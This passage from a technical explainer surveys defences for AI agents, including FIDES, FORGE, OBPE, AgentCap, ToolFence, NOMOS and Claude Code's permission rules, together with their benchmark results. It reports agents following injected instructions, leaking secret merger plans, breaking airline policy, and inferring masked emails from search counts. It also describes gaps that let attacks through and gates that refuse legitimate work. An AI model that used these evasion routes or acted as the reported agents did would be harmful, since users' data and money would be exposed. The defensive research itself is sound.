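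The policies made the agent much less useful. With no attack under way, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without the policies and 42% with them, averaging the four settings equally. FIDES completed 50% with the policies on. The paper's claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks compares only the two protected agents, so it reflects the tasks recovered by hiding the data, not the total lost to the policies. Some tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. Others failed by design, including banking tasks that required the agent to read a file and carry out its instructions. With OpenAI's o1, which handled the variables better, FIDES's lead over the protected basic agent grew to 16 percentage points. That evaluation did not include answers limited to yes or no, which might have allowed FIDES to complete more tasks.

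### Labels in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could use FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. Microsoft's documentation describes this version as experimental and so far available only in Python. This version uses the same two parts and combining rule, but adds a third level of confidentiality, "user identity", for data such as credentials and personal details.

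The documentation's example is an agent that sorts issues in a GitHub repository. An attacker files an issue containing an instruction to read the project's secrets file and post its contents as a comment. The issue is untrusted and public, while the secrets file is trusted and private. After the agent reads both, its context is untrusted and private. The developer has allowed the comment tool to run only in a public context, so the framework blocks the post. The framework would also block an instruction to overwrite a file, because the developer has set the file-writing tool to refuse an untrusted context. But it doesn't stop the agent from reading the secrets file, so the secrets still reach the model.

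Developers can have the framework block such calls or ask a person to approve them. They can also leave enforcement off at first and use the log to see which calls it would have stopped. By default, the framework hides untrusted content in variables, as FIDES does in the paper.

If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the framework treats the output as untrusted and public. The documentation describes this as failing "closed rather than open", which is true of integrity but not of confidentiality. If the unlabelled tool reads customer records, the confidentiality check will not stop the agent from posting them, because the framework treats them as public. Only an integrity check on the posting tool could stop the agent.

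### FORGE: rules over a graph of events

FORGE, described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), needs no special planning model. It treats the agent as a component that may attempt anything and places a monitor outside it. Code added to the harness sends each message, tool call and tool result to a service that builds a graph. An arrow from one event to a later one means the first may have influenced the second. For instance, each message from the model has arrows leading to it from every message in the history the model received.

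Before an action takes effect, the monitor consults the graph and a set of rules in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones. Evaluating a Datalog policy always ends with a definite result, which a program deciding whether to release an email needs. One of the paper's rules reads, in words: deny an action if it sends something to an outsider, untrusted input may have influenced it, and it may carry sensitive data. In slightly simplified notation:

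```
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
```

Here `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The last line makes an event tainted if it depends on another tainted event, so taint carries through any number of steps. Two similar lines define `HasSecret`. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction, then reads an internal merger plan, and then tries to email an outsider. The email depends on both documents, so the monitor blocks it. If the agent had read only the supplier's document, this rule would have allowed the email.

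Palumbo and colleagues tested this rule and a version of Bell–LaPadula on a GPT-4.1-mini agent with access to classified files. When the agent had only a written instruction not to leak data, it sent the top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. Under each policy, it never sent them and still completed the legitimate task every time. The mean time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds. The agent could read the plans when it had top-secret clearance, but "no write down" blocked every attempt to email them. When it had only secret clearance, the plans did not appear in its list of files.

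FORGE's rules can also require that earlier events happened in a certain order. In a trial with a coding assistant, the monitor blocked the assistant from publishing code until security scans had passed after every edit. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL has no explicit language for rules about a whole run, and checks each call using the tool, its arguments and their provenance at that moment.

FORGE's main test on AgentDojo compared FIDES's policy with a more selective one that checks the provenance of individual arguments. Under the selective policy, an agent that has read an untrusted page may still email an address the user typed. The user's request must also call for the kind of action proposed, such as a deletion, and usually identify its target. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE uses the file listing to identify that file. This rule needed an added safeguard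 because once the agent had deleted the largest file, the next largest became a permitted target.

All four configurations in the table used GPT-4o and repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results. With the tool filter, a model reads the user's request before work begins and chooses which tools to permit.

| Protection added | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect | Mean time per run |
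|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.4 s |
| FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% | 10.2 s |
| FORGE's provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% | 7.7 s |

The two policies were about equally secure, but the agent completed almost twice as many tasks under the provenance policy. The test compared only the policies, not the complete systems. The researchers applied FIDES's policy to AgentDojo's standard agent, without the FIDES planner that hides untrusted data and recovers lost tasks. Even the provenance policy reduced the number of tasks completed by about a quarter when there was no attack. The researchers did not record the cost of the model calls in this test.

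Rules written for a particular business can be much less disruptive. Palumbo and colleagues also turned an airline's and a retailer's customer-service policies into Datalog and tested them on a second benchmark, τ²-Bench, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The monitor raised the share of successful trials from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. When the monitor blocks a call, it returns an explanation, so the agent can correct a mistake and try again. The average cost of an airline conversation rose from 25.7 to 26.6 US cents.

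### What the guarantees assume

Palumbo and colleagues state two conditions for FORGE. The monitor must intercept every relevant action before it takes effect, and the facts it receives must be accurate. The first condition fails when a tool opens its own network connection, bypassing the software that FORGE watches. It also fails for the agent's final answer to the user, which is not a tool call. In every attack that took effect under the two policies in the table, the agent's final answer recommended a hotel that the attacker wanted to promote.

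Labels are often guesses. For example, FIDES treats an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, but acknowledges that someone may have shared the email more widely. FIDES also suggests that a system could relabel an untrusted document as trusted after a prompt-injection detector has passed it. Any action that depends on the new label would then be only as safe as the detector is reliable.

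FIDES's formal guarantee also covers only data that passes directly into a call. Suppose an agent posts a harmless public message only if a confidential file mentions a certain company. The message contains nothing from the file, but anyone who sees it and knows the task can infer that the file mentions the company. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent such leaks, because that would have meant forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

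A monitor enforces its policy even when the policy is wrong. In AgentDojo's travel setting, a user asked for a hotel in Paris within a price limit, and the attacker asked for the most expensive one on the same dates. FORGE's provenance policy had no rule about prices, so it allowed the attacker's booking in a few runs without the repeated request. Having a language model write the policy introduces other errors. The researchers had a model translate the airline's rules into Datalog five times. Each version agreed with an automated judge on every decision examined while the model was writing it. In 15 new trials per version, the success rate ranged from 67% to 100%, compared with 100% for a handwritten policy. Most failures came from a rule that required an approved reason for every cancellation, although the airline required one only when the customer was relying on travel insurance. The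 trials covered just three tasks, but they show that a policy can fit all the recorded cases and still block legitimate work.

Policies also need maintenance, which CaMeL lists among its main burdens. Like Meta's executives, it warns that users may approve requests by reflex. Labels that spread too far add to those requests. In Microsoft's framework, one untrusted issue in the context makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it, so a later action may need approval even if the issue did not affect it. Companies can reduce the interruptions by tracking individual arguments, as FORGE does, or by checking only the arguments of selected calls without tracking all the data, but both methods need more detailed rules.

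All three systems also trust the user. If an employee asks an agent to send the customer list to a personal email account, both the plan and the recipient come from a trusted source. A rule about who may read the list could still stop the email. If the employee asks the agent to delete a project's backups, a provenance check alone won't stop the deletion, so the company has to rely on other limits, such as the employee's access rights.

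An agent can also misread an honest request. FORGE's provenance policy could allow the subscription renewal in OpenAI's invoice example, because it checks whether the user asked for a payment and where the payee's details came from, but not whether the company owes the money.

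## Policy gates at the tool: OBPE, AgentCap, ToolFence and NOMOS

A purchase-order check run before the payment goes out could catch the renewal. A policy gate can run such checks. It is software outside the model that allows, refuses or holds a tool call before the call takes effect.

The gate sits between the agent and the service because neither is well placed to apply the organisation's rules. A rule in the prompt relies on the same model that reads the hostile text. The service applies its own rules reliably, but it can usually check only what the credential permits, not which agent is using it or for what task. The gate can check both the agent and the task. It can also withhold the service's credential from the agent, so an agent that bypasses the gate cannot log in.

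Security engineers divide such a gate into two parts. The policy decision point decides whether a call may proceed, and the policy enforcement point forwards the call or stops it. In an office building with card readers, a central computer checks each card against a list of who may enter each room, and the lock on the door opens or stays shut accordingly. Separating the parts lets an organisation keep its rules in one place and apply them at many tools.

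### OBPE: controlling the request and the response

Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE) is a proxy that every tool call and every reply must pass through. Millstone and colleagues developed it at the software company Redpanda Data for cases like their agent that should summarise one project but holds a credential for many. It applies three controls:

- Authorisation decides whether this agent may perform this operation on this resource, such as listing the issues in one project.
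- Exposure control limits what passes in an exchange that the policy allows. The proxy can narrow a query before sending it, and can drop records, remove fields or mask text in the reply.
- Semantic gating examines the values in the call or conditions outside it. A software deployment may be part of the agent's job during the day but need approval after hours.

Exposure control makes plain reads safer. An issue's description may contain both the fault that the agent has to summarise and a password that someone pasted in. OBPE can mask the password and release the rest, whereas a gate that could only allow or block the read would have to withhold the whole issue or release the password with it.

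A call goes through the proxy as follows:

1. The platform that runs the agent attaches the agent's identity to the call, separately from the arguments that the agent writes. The agent therefore can't get a looser policy by claiming to be a different agent.
2. A connector, which a developer writes for each service, translates the call into the policy's terms: who is acting, what the action is, on which resource and with which arguments.
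3. The proxy applies the policy, and the result is permit, deny or defer.
4. For a permitted call, the proxy narrows the request where the policy requires it and sends it to the service.
5. When the reply arrives, the proxy drops records, removes or masks fields, and passes what remains to the agent.

For a deferred call, the proxy stores a copy, sends nothing to the service and reports to the agent only that the call is pending. An authorised approver decides through a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge. Approval releases the stored call unchanged, so the agent can't substitute another recipient afterwards. If no decision arrives in time, the call expires and is treated as denied. The version that Millstone and colleagues released can hold a call but can't resume it. Redpanda's private production system has the remaining steps, but the researchers did not evaluate them.

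### The data owner's ceiling

Two people may have a legitimate interest in what an agent can do with a company's records: the person responsible for the records and the developer who builds the agent. OBPE gives each of them a policy. The data owner's policy sets the most that any agent may do, and the agent's policy can only reduce it. Suppose an agent works with a company's issue tracker under these two policies:

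| | Owner's policy | Agent's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Alpha, Beta | Alpha | Alpha |
| Fields | Title, description, assignee | Title, description, customer's email | Title, description |
| Most records per reply | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Reopening a closed issue | Wait for approval | Allow | Wait for approval |

The developer has asked for customers' email addresses and for permission to reopen issues without approval. The owner's policy grants neither request, so they have no effect.

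Millstone and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let *T*(*S*) be the set of exchanges that the owner's policy *S* allows by itself, and *T*(*S*, *A*) the set that remains when the agent's policy *A* also applies. Then

*T*(*S*, *A*) ⊆ *T*(*S*).

The proof follows from how the proxy combines the policies. It takes the stricter of two decisions, the lower of two limits, and only the records and fields that both policies allow. None of these operations can expand what is allowed, and the order of the rules doesn't affect the result. The proxy also cannot do more than the service's credential permits.

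Like FORGE's guarantee, the proof assumes that every call passes through the gate and that the facts about each call are accurate. It also takes the owner's policy as given, even if that policy mistakenly allows the release of salary data.

### Testing OBPE on simulated services

Millstone and colleagues tested OBPE on their own simulations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work and support requests. They wrote 71 tasks and ran 3,621 trials with agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. One group of agents had no rules about data, another had six rules in the prompt, and a third had the same six rules and OBPE. They counted a failure if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change went through. The figures in the last two rows come from a language model acting as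 judge.

| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work fulfilled with no failure or leak | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

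The rules in the prompt made the agents' answers more discreet, but the models still received protected data in more than half the trials. Checking the answers afterwards didn't help much either. When a second model reviewed the messages of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 58.6% of trials still failed, because the review came after the tools had run. When scenarios were weighted equally, regardless of how many tasks each had, adding OBPE to the prompt rules reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

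Another comparison shows how much of the protection came from exposure control. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, controls on whole records and calls prevented failures in 46.7% of trials. This rose to 69.4% with sensitive fields removed, 88.6% with fields masked and writes restricted, and 100% with patterns such as passwords masked inside text. The 100% result is specific to this test, since no list of patterns will match every secret.

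The researchers chose mostly tasks that required OBPE to intervene, so the fall in fulfilled tasks does not show how often it would obstruct ordinary work. OBPE had to deny ten tasks, defer two and alter the data in 54, while only five needed no intervention. The judge marked the denied and deferred tasks as unfulfilled even though stopping them was correct. A company would need to test OBPE on its everyday traffic to learn how many legitimate calls it blocks.

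### Cedar and Amazon's AgentCore Policy

OBPE's permit and deny rules use Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon created. A Cedar rule names a principal (who is acting), an action and a resource, and may add conditions. For the invoice agent, a company could write:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"send_payment",
  resource == Service::"payments"
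) when {
  context.amount <= 5000 && context.order_approved
};
```

This rule lets the invoice agent send payments of up to $5,000 that have an approved purchase order. Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` rule matches, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. The software that calls Cedar supplies the values under `context`, and it must take `order_approved` from the purchasing system, not from the agent.

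Cedar is a restricted language, so its rules are easier to analyse than ordinary program code. An analysis tool can find rules that conflict, rules that never apply and rules that deny everything. It can't determine whether the company meant to set the limit at 5,000 dollars or 500. Cedar has no commands for shortening a reply or masking a field, so OBPE adds these as annotations to the rules.

Amazon uses Cedar in AgentCore Policy, which controls agents' calls to tools behind a gateway. Each tool corresponds to a Cedar action, so a company can write rules for individual tools. Millstone and colleagues compared OBPE with AgentCore Policy as described in its documentation. They report that AgentCore Policy does not remove selected records from a reply and has no equivalent of an owner's policy that the agent's policy can only narrow.

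### AgentCap: a token for each approved call

OBPE's proxy both decides and enforces. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, give these jobs to separate components connected by a capability token, a short-lived credential that permits one specified kind of action. AgentCap works with MCP tools. Suppose an agent wants to pay a bill:

1. The agent proposes a call to `send_money` and declares an intent, such as `pay_bill`. A wrapper around the tools passes the proposal to the policy engine, which is the decision point.
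2. The engine looks up the tool in its catalogue and refuses the call if the tool isn't there.
3. It checks the agent, which must not be in a sandbox and must have a high enough trust score.
4. It checks the request. The policy must list the declared intent for this tool, and protected arguments such as the recipient must have support in a trusted source.
5. It checks the session. The agent must already hold tokens for any required earlier steps, and the new token must not complete a forbidden combination.
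6. If every check passes, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and intent, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls.
7. The gateway, which is the enforcement point, verifies the signature and checks that the token is still valid, has calls left, and matches the agent, action and resource. It then forwards the call to the tool.

Part of the researchers' banking policy reads:

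```
grant send_money {
  action: write
  intent: [pay_bill, send_payment]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [get_balance]
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

The policy lets an agent send money only if the purpose is to pay a bill or make a payment, the agent's trust score is at least 0.8, and the agent has already obtained permission to check the balance. The token covers one call and expires after 30 seconds. Under the policy's last line, the engine refuses the call if the payee's account appears only in untrusted text, such as a transaction record that an attacker has edited. If the user's request also contains the account, the payment can go ahead.

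The model supplies the declared intent, so a tricked or mistaken agent could still declare `pay_bill`. The declared intent prevents the agent from using a token issued for one purpose under another, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that it does not prove good behaviour. The token does not contain the recipient or the amount, so AgentCap relies on its wrapper to send the tool the same arguments that the engine checked.

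The trust score falls by 30% after each refused or abnormal call and recovers slowly after normal ones. One refusal reduces the default starting score of 0.8 to 0.56, which is too low for `send_money` under this policy. By the published formula, the agent would then need 79 normal calls in a row before it could pay anyone. The steep drop contains an attack quickly, but an honest mistake early in a session could stop an accounts agent from doing its job.

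An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent in the same session. The new token covers the same action and resource, and its lifetime and number of calls can't exceed those of the original. Each transfer reduces the number of further transfers possible.

AgentCap reports tests on AgentDojo, with 949 attacks, and on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark, with 1,054. The policies were written from the tthe tools' descriptions and the user tasks, then frozen before the tests. On AgentDojo, AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, the attack success rate fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4. These figures come from one run per condition, so they don't show how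 much the results vary. Checking each operation took a median of less than 0.2 milliseconds.

### ToolFence: limits from the user's request

A policy written in advance can allow payments in general, but it can't specify the payee of a bill the user hasn't mentioned yet. ToolFence therefore has a model write new limits for each task. The model receives only the user's request and a list of tools that the system's operator has reviewed, so hostile text can't influence the limits. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, this model doesn't plan the task, so the agent can choose its own steps within the limits.

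*ToolFence* uses `send_money(recipient, amount)` to explain why a list of permitted tools is too coarse. Once the tool is on the list, the agent can send money to anyone. If the user asked it to pay 100 dollars to BillPay and an attacker changes the recipient to Mallory, the tool and amount stay the same. ToolFence's limits therefore specify where the value of each argument may come from:

- An attested argument must exactly match a value in the user's request or in a trusted record fixed before the task begins.
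- A derived argument must appear in a named part of the output of a named tool during the current session.
- A free argument may have any value that the agent chooses, because it carries no authority.

In the BillPay case, both arguments are attested and the limits allow one payment. Before each call, a monitor that uses no language model checks the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses left. It refuses the payment to Mallory and a second payment to BillPay. If the user had asked the agent to pay whoever a particular bill names, the recipient would be a derived argument. The monitor could then confirm that the account came from the bill, but not that the bill was genuine.

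The model that writes the limits may overlook a step that the task needs. When the agent proposes such a step, a separate model reviews it and can add a permission with its own limits. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, removing this review reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence. The checks on arguments supplied most of the protection. Removing them instead of the review raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

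The ToolFence paper reports its developers' own tests on four public benchmarks. With Qwen3-max, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 21.2% to zero, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On MCPTox, which hides instructions in tool descriptions, the attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 6.1%. ToolFence resists these attacks because its limits depend on the operator's reviewed list, not on the tool supplier's descriptions. In a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, tasks took an average of 10.3 seconds with ToolFence, 6.3 without a defence and 81.7 with CaMeL.

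It did much less well on AgentLAB, where attackers spread their instructions over several records that the agent reads during a long task. Attacks still succeeded 29.4% of the time, down from 76.3%. The harmful step could look like a necessary part of the work by the time the agent proposed it, and the reviewing model sometimes granted permissions that were too broad.

### NOMOS: compiling a written policy

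Limits derived from a user's request also depend on how much the request specifies. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes a policy for each task. In the banking test, all 16 attacks that got past Progent involved requests that did not name the payee's account, such as one to pay a bill like last month's. An organisation's written policy can fill this gap with a general rule, for example that the agent may pay only people the user has named or the account has paid before.

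Companies write such policies in prose, so someone has to convert them into rules that software can apply. NOMOS automates most of this work:

1. A program splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model converts each clause into candidate rules. It must choose conditions from a fixed list that a person has prepared, such as "the ticket is basic economy" or "the user has confirmed". The model does this five times.
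3. A program compares each candidate with the names and arguments of the available tools, and repairs or rejects candidates that could not work.
4. The compiler keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the five attempts, each with the sentence it came from.

The gate then applies the rules without a language model. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an injected claim that the user has approved a transfer has no effect. The agent must ask the user to confirm each change separately. When the gate refuses a call, it returns the relevant clause so that the agent can correct itself. OBPE gives no reason for a denial, which makes recovery harder for an honest agent but reveals less of the policy to an attacker.

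The compiler's checks proved necessary when Yu and colleagues applied NOMOS to the airline and retail policies in τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark that FORGE's developers also used. Of the candidate rules, 29 of 79 for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer could not have worked as written. One retail rule blocked every tool, including the two that verify identity, until the agent had verified the customer's identity, so no conversation could have got past it. When the researchers turned off all the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules were unusable. A larger model from a leading developer made some of the same errors.

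A rule can also be enforced correctly but misstate the policy. A telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that the unprotected agent had completed successfully.

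### NOMOS's violation rates and a model-based checker

In their main test, Yu and colleagues used an agent based on Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model. They ran 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each, and counted how many of the calls that changed something broke the policy. They identified violations using separate rules they wrote by hand, because NOMOS's own rules would have missed violations of any part of the policy that NOMOS had left out.

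| | Changes made | Violations | Violation rate | Rate if one confirmation covers several changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline, NOMOS | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail, NOMOS | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 5.3% |

The airline agent made far fewer changes with the gate but completed no fewer tasks. Its success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be due to chance. The share of tasks it completed in all three attempts rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, a statistically significant increase. An improper cancellation counts as a failed task, so preventing one gives the agent another chance to succeed. The retail agent's success rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be due to chance.

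The violation rates without a gate may not apply to the strongest agents. Gemma 4 26B is a fairly small model, and the only other model in these tests, Llama 3.3 70B, dates from 2024. With Llama, the airline violation rate fell from 86.9% without a gate to 7.1% with one.

Yu and colleagues also built a checker modelled on PolicyGuard, in which a language model reads the conversation before every change. On the airline tasks, the agent succeeded 47.2% of the time with this checker and 47.6% with NOMOS. The checker needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations and made them 74% longer on average, while NOMOS's gate took about three microseconds per decision. When the checker used a smaller model that a company could run on its own computers, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts fell to 16.0%, compared with 32.0% for NOMOS. These results favour fixed rules on speed and cost, but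 they measure completed tasks, so they don't establish which method prevents more violations.

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own for its four settings. They revised the banking policy once, after seeing its effect on ordinary tasks. In the banking setting, the gate reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero and the rate of task completion without an attack from 79.2% to 70.8%. In other settings, it lowered task completion by up to 76 percentage points, because many legitimate tasks required the agent to act on names or addresses it had found by reading.

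### Missing rules and unfamiliar tasks

NOMOS's 40 remaining retail violations came mostly from gaps in its rules. Twenty-one broke two clauses that the compiler had not converted into rules, one on where a refund may go and one against exchanging an item for the same item. Another 14 broke the confirmation clause, mainly because the compiler had not attached that rule to the tool for changing a customer's address. The compiler produced no candidate rules from two of the airline policy's eight sections and four of the retail policy's twelve.

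The handwritten rules had gaps too. They originally lacked the same two retail clauses, and the measured violation rate with the gate was 3.3%. Adding the clauses raised it to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. A low violation rate is therefore evidence of compliance only with the clauses that the test includes.

A missing rule lets violations through if the gate allows actions by default, and blocks legitimate work if the gate refuses them by default. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of refusing by default on unfamiliar tasks. A language model wrote ActGov's policies, and a solver checked that they met certain security conditions by searching for logical counterexamples. Fixed rules determine the decision at run time, although a language model still extracts some of the facts they use.

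AgentDyn is a benchmark with less predictable tasks than AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 76.7% of tasks without a defence, 60.0% with policies that ActGov had developed on other AgentDyn cases, and 10.0% with policies developed on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded with the AgentDojo policies, but an agent that refuses nearly everything would also refuse most attacks. The solver could show that the policies met their security conditions, but it could not show that they suited the new tasks.

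### Ambiguous wording

The airline's policy requires the user's confirmation before certain changes, but it does not make clear whether one "yes" to a list of three changes confirms all of them. Yu and colleagues' rules required a separate confirmation for each change. When they let one answer cover the list, the violation rate without the gate fell from 66.3% to 36.8%, so nearly half of the measured violations depended on how this requirement was interpreted. NOMOS made a large difference under either interpretation, but a company would have to choose one before it could tell whether its agent was complying.

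A different problem arose when NOMOS turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocked the flight-update tool for all basic economy tickets. The same tool changes the cabin, and the airline's policy allows basic economy passengers to move to a better cabin on the same flights. A sample of refusals included four in which the gate had wrongly blocked such an upgrade. The handwritten rules contained the same mistake, so comparing them with NOMOS's rules did not reveal it.

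### Mislabelled tools

A gate can apply policy only to the parts of a tool that someone has described. If OBPE's connector leaves out a field, for example, no policy can mask that field. Tools often don't declare the structure of their output. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers, of which only 234 did. For the rest, the company has to describe each tool's replies itself and update the description when the tool changes.

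Both AgentCap and NOMOS let attacks through for this reason. Some attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o under AgentCap used arguments that the policy had not marked as sensitive, or values from fields it had not marked as untrusted. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, one of NOMOS's rules checked an argument named `recipient`, but some tools it guarded used another name. The rule never applied to those tools, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. Yu and colleagues replaced it with a broader rule that checked every argument naming a target. This stopped all 15 but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

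### Allowed calls with a forbidden result

A gate that judges one call at a time can allow a series of calls that together do something it should prevent. In OBPE's tests, one agent could not see customers' email addresses but could search by them and see how many records matched. It found two addresses containing "@partner", then one containing "yara" and one containing "singh". The proxy had hidden the addresses correctly, but the counts revealed parts of them. In four other trials, the agent worked out a hidden address in full from a person's name and the company's usual format. No gate on tool calls can prevent this kind of inference, because the agent makes it from information it was allowed to have.

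Payments can add up in the same way. In NOMOS's banking tests with Llama 3.3 70B, a user had only asked a question, but an injected instruction led the agent to make four transfers of $10,000 each to someone the account had paid before. The attacker received nothing, so the benchmark did not count the attack as successful. The policy allowed payments to known payees without requiring that the user had requested each payment.

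An AgentCap policy can prohibit an agent from holding two permissions in the same session, such as one to read sensitive records and another to send messages outside the company. A separate program checks the policy before use and lists the dangerous combinations it still allows. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the program checked all 28 pairs and found none that joined sensitive data to an outside channel. It also found that no agent could get permission to delete a customer, because two of the rules conflicted. These restrictions apply within a session, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tracking data through an agent's lasting memory to future work.

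Limits on running totals need a reliable record of earlier calls. A rule that allows $10,000 a day must count payments still waiting for approval and prevent two simultaneous calls from each using the last of the allowance. ToolFence handles part of this by reserving one use of a permission before it sends the call. OBPE's design includes a gate based on totals, but the released software does not implement it, so Millstone and colleagues' tests do not show whether it works.

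## Claude Code: human approval and automated review

A fixed rule can decide only the cases its writer foresaw. In many other cases, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally prompted the user to decide. Since March 2026, a second language model can decide instead, in what Anthropic calls auto mode.

Claude Code usually works on a programmer's own computer. It edits files, connects to outside services through MCP and runs commands in the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. A shell command can list a folder, publish source code or delete a production database, so knowing that Claude Code has permission to use the shell is little help in predicting what a particular command will do.

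### Permission rules, prompts and the sandbox

Claude Code first compares each tool call with permission rules, which users and administrators write in settings files. A matching deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask the user for approval, and an allow rule lets the call run. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A developer therefore can't use a narrow allow rule to override a company's broad deny rule. The harness enforces the rules, so instructions to the model can't change them.

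Rules for shell commands match the command's text, so they are easy to write but incomplete. For example, a rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository, doesn't block a push with an option between `git` and `push`. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program.

If no rule covers an action, the session's permission mode determines what happens. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows the user most commands and file edits before they take effect. The user can refuse, approve once, or approve and opt out of being asked again. For a shell command, opting out saves an allow rule for future sessions. Most read-only commands, such as listing a folder, run without a prompt.

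The sandbox limits which files and network domains a shell command can reach once it runs. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the user sets these limits and the operating system enforces them on each command and any program it starts. The network limit is an egress control, a restriction on the outside destinations software can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the sandbox in October 2025, argues that the two limits depend on each other. A hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys if there were no network limit, and without the file limit it could tamper with the system, escape the sandbox and regain network access.

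The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code also reads and edits files with built-in tools, and a University of Vermont guide points out that shell commands can reach the same files, so a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Anthropic considers the sandbox alone insufficient for unattended work and suggests running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine, which isolates it from the rest of the computer.

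### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts protect only the users who read them. Anthropic's engineering account from March, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, which suggests that they examine a proposal more closely when it describes a whole task.

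Many users had also reduced the number of prompts by weakening the rules. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users or of those with a rule. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. In addition, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

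The sandbox reduces approval prompts without removing protection. Anthropic's figure is 84% fewer prompts, as cited by Ji, Li and colleagues, who tested auto mode independently. But users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and work that needs the wider network or the host computer can't be done inside it. Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise turn off the checks.

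### From research preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as a research preview on the Team plan. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported at the time that an administrator had to approve its use. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude through Anthropic's API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

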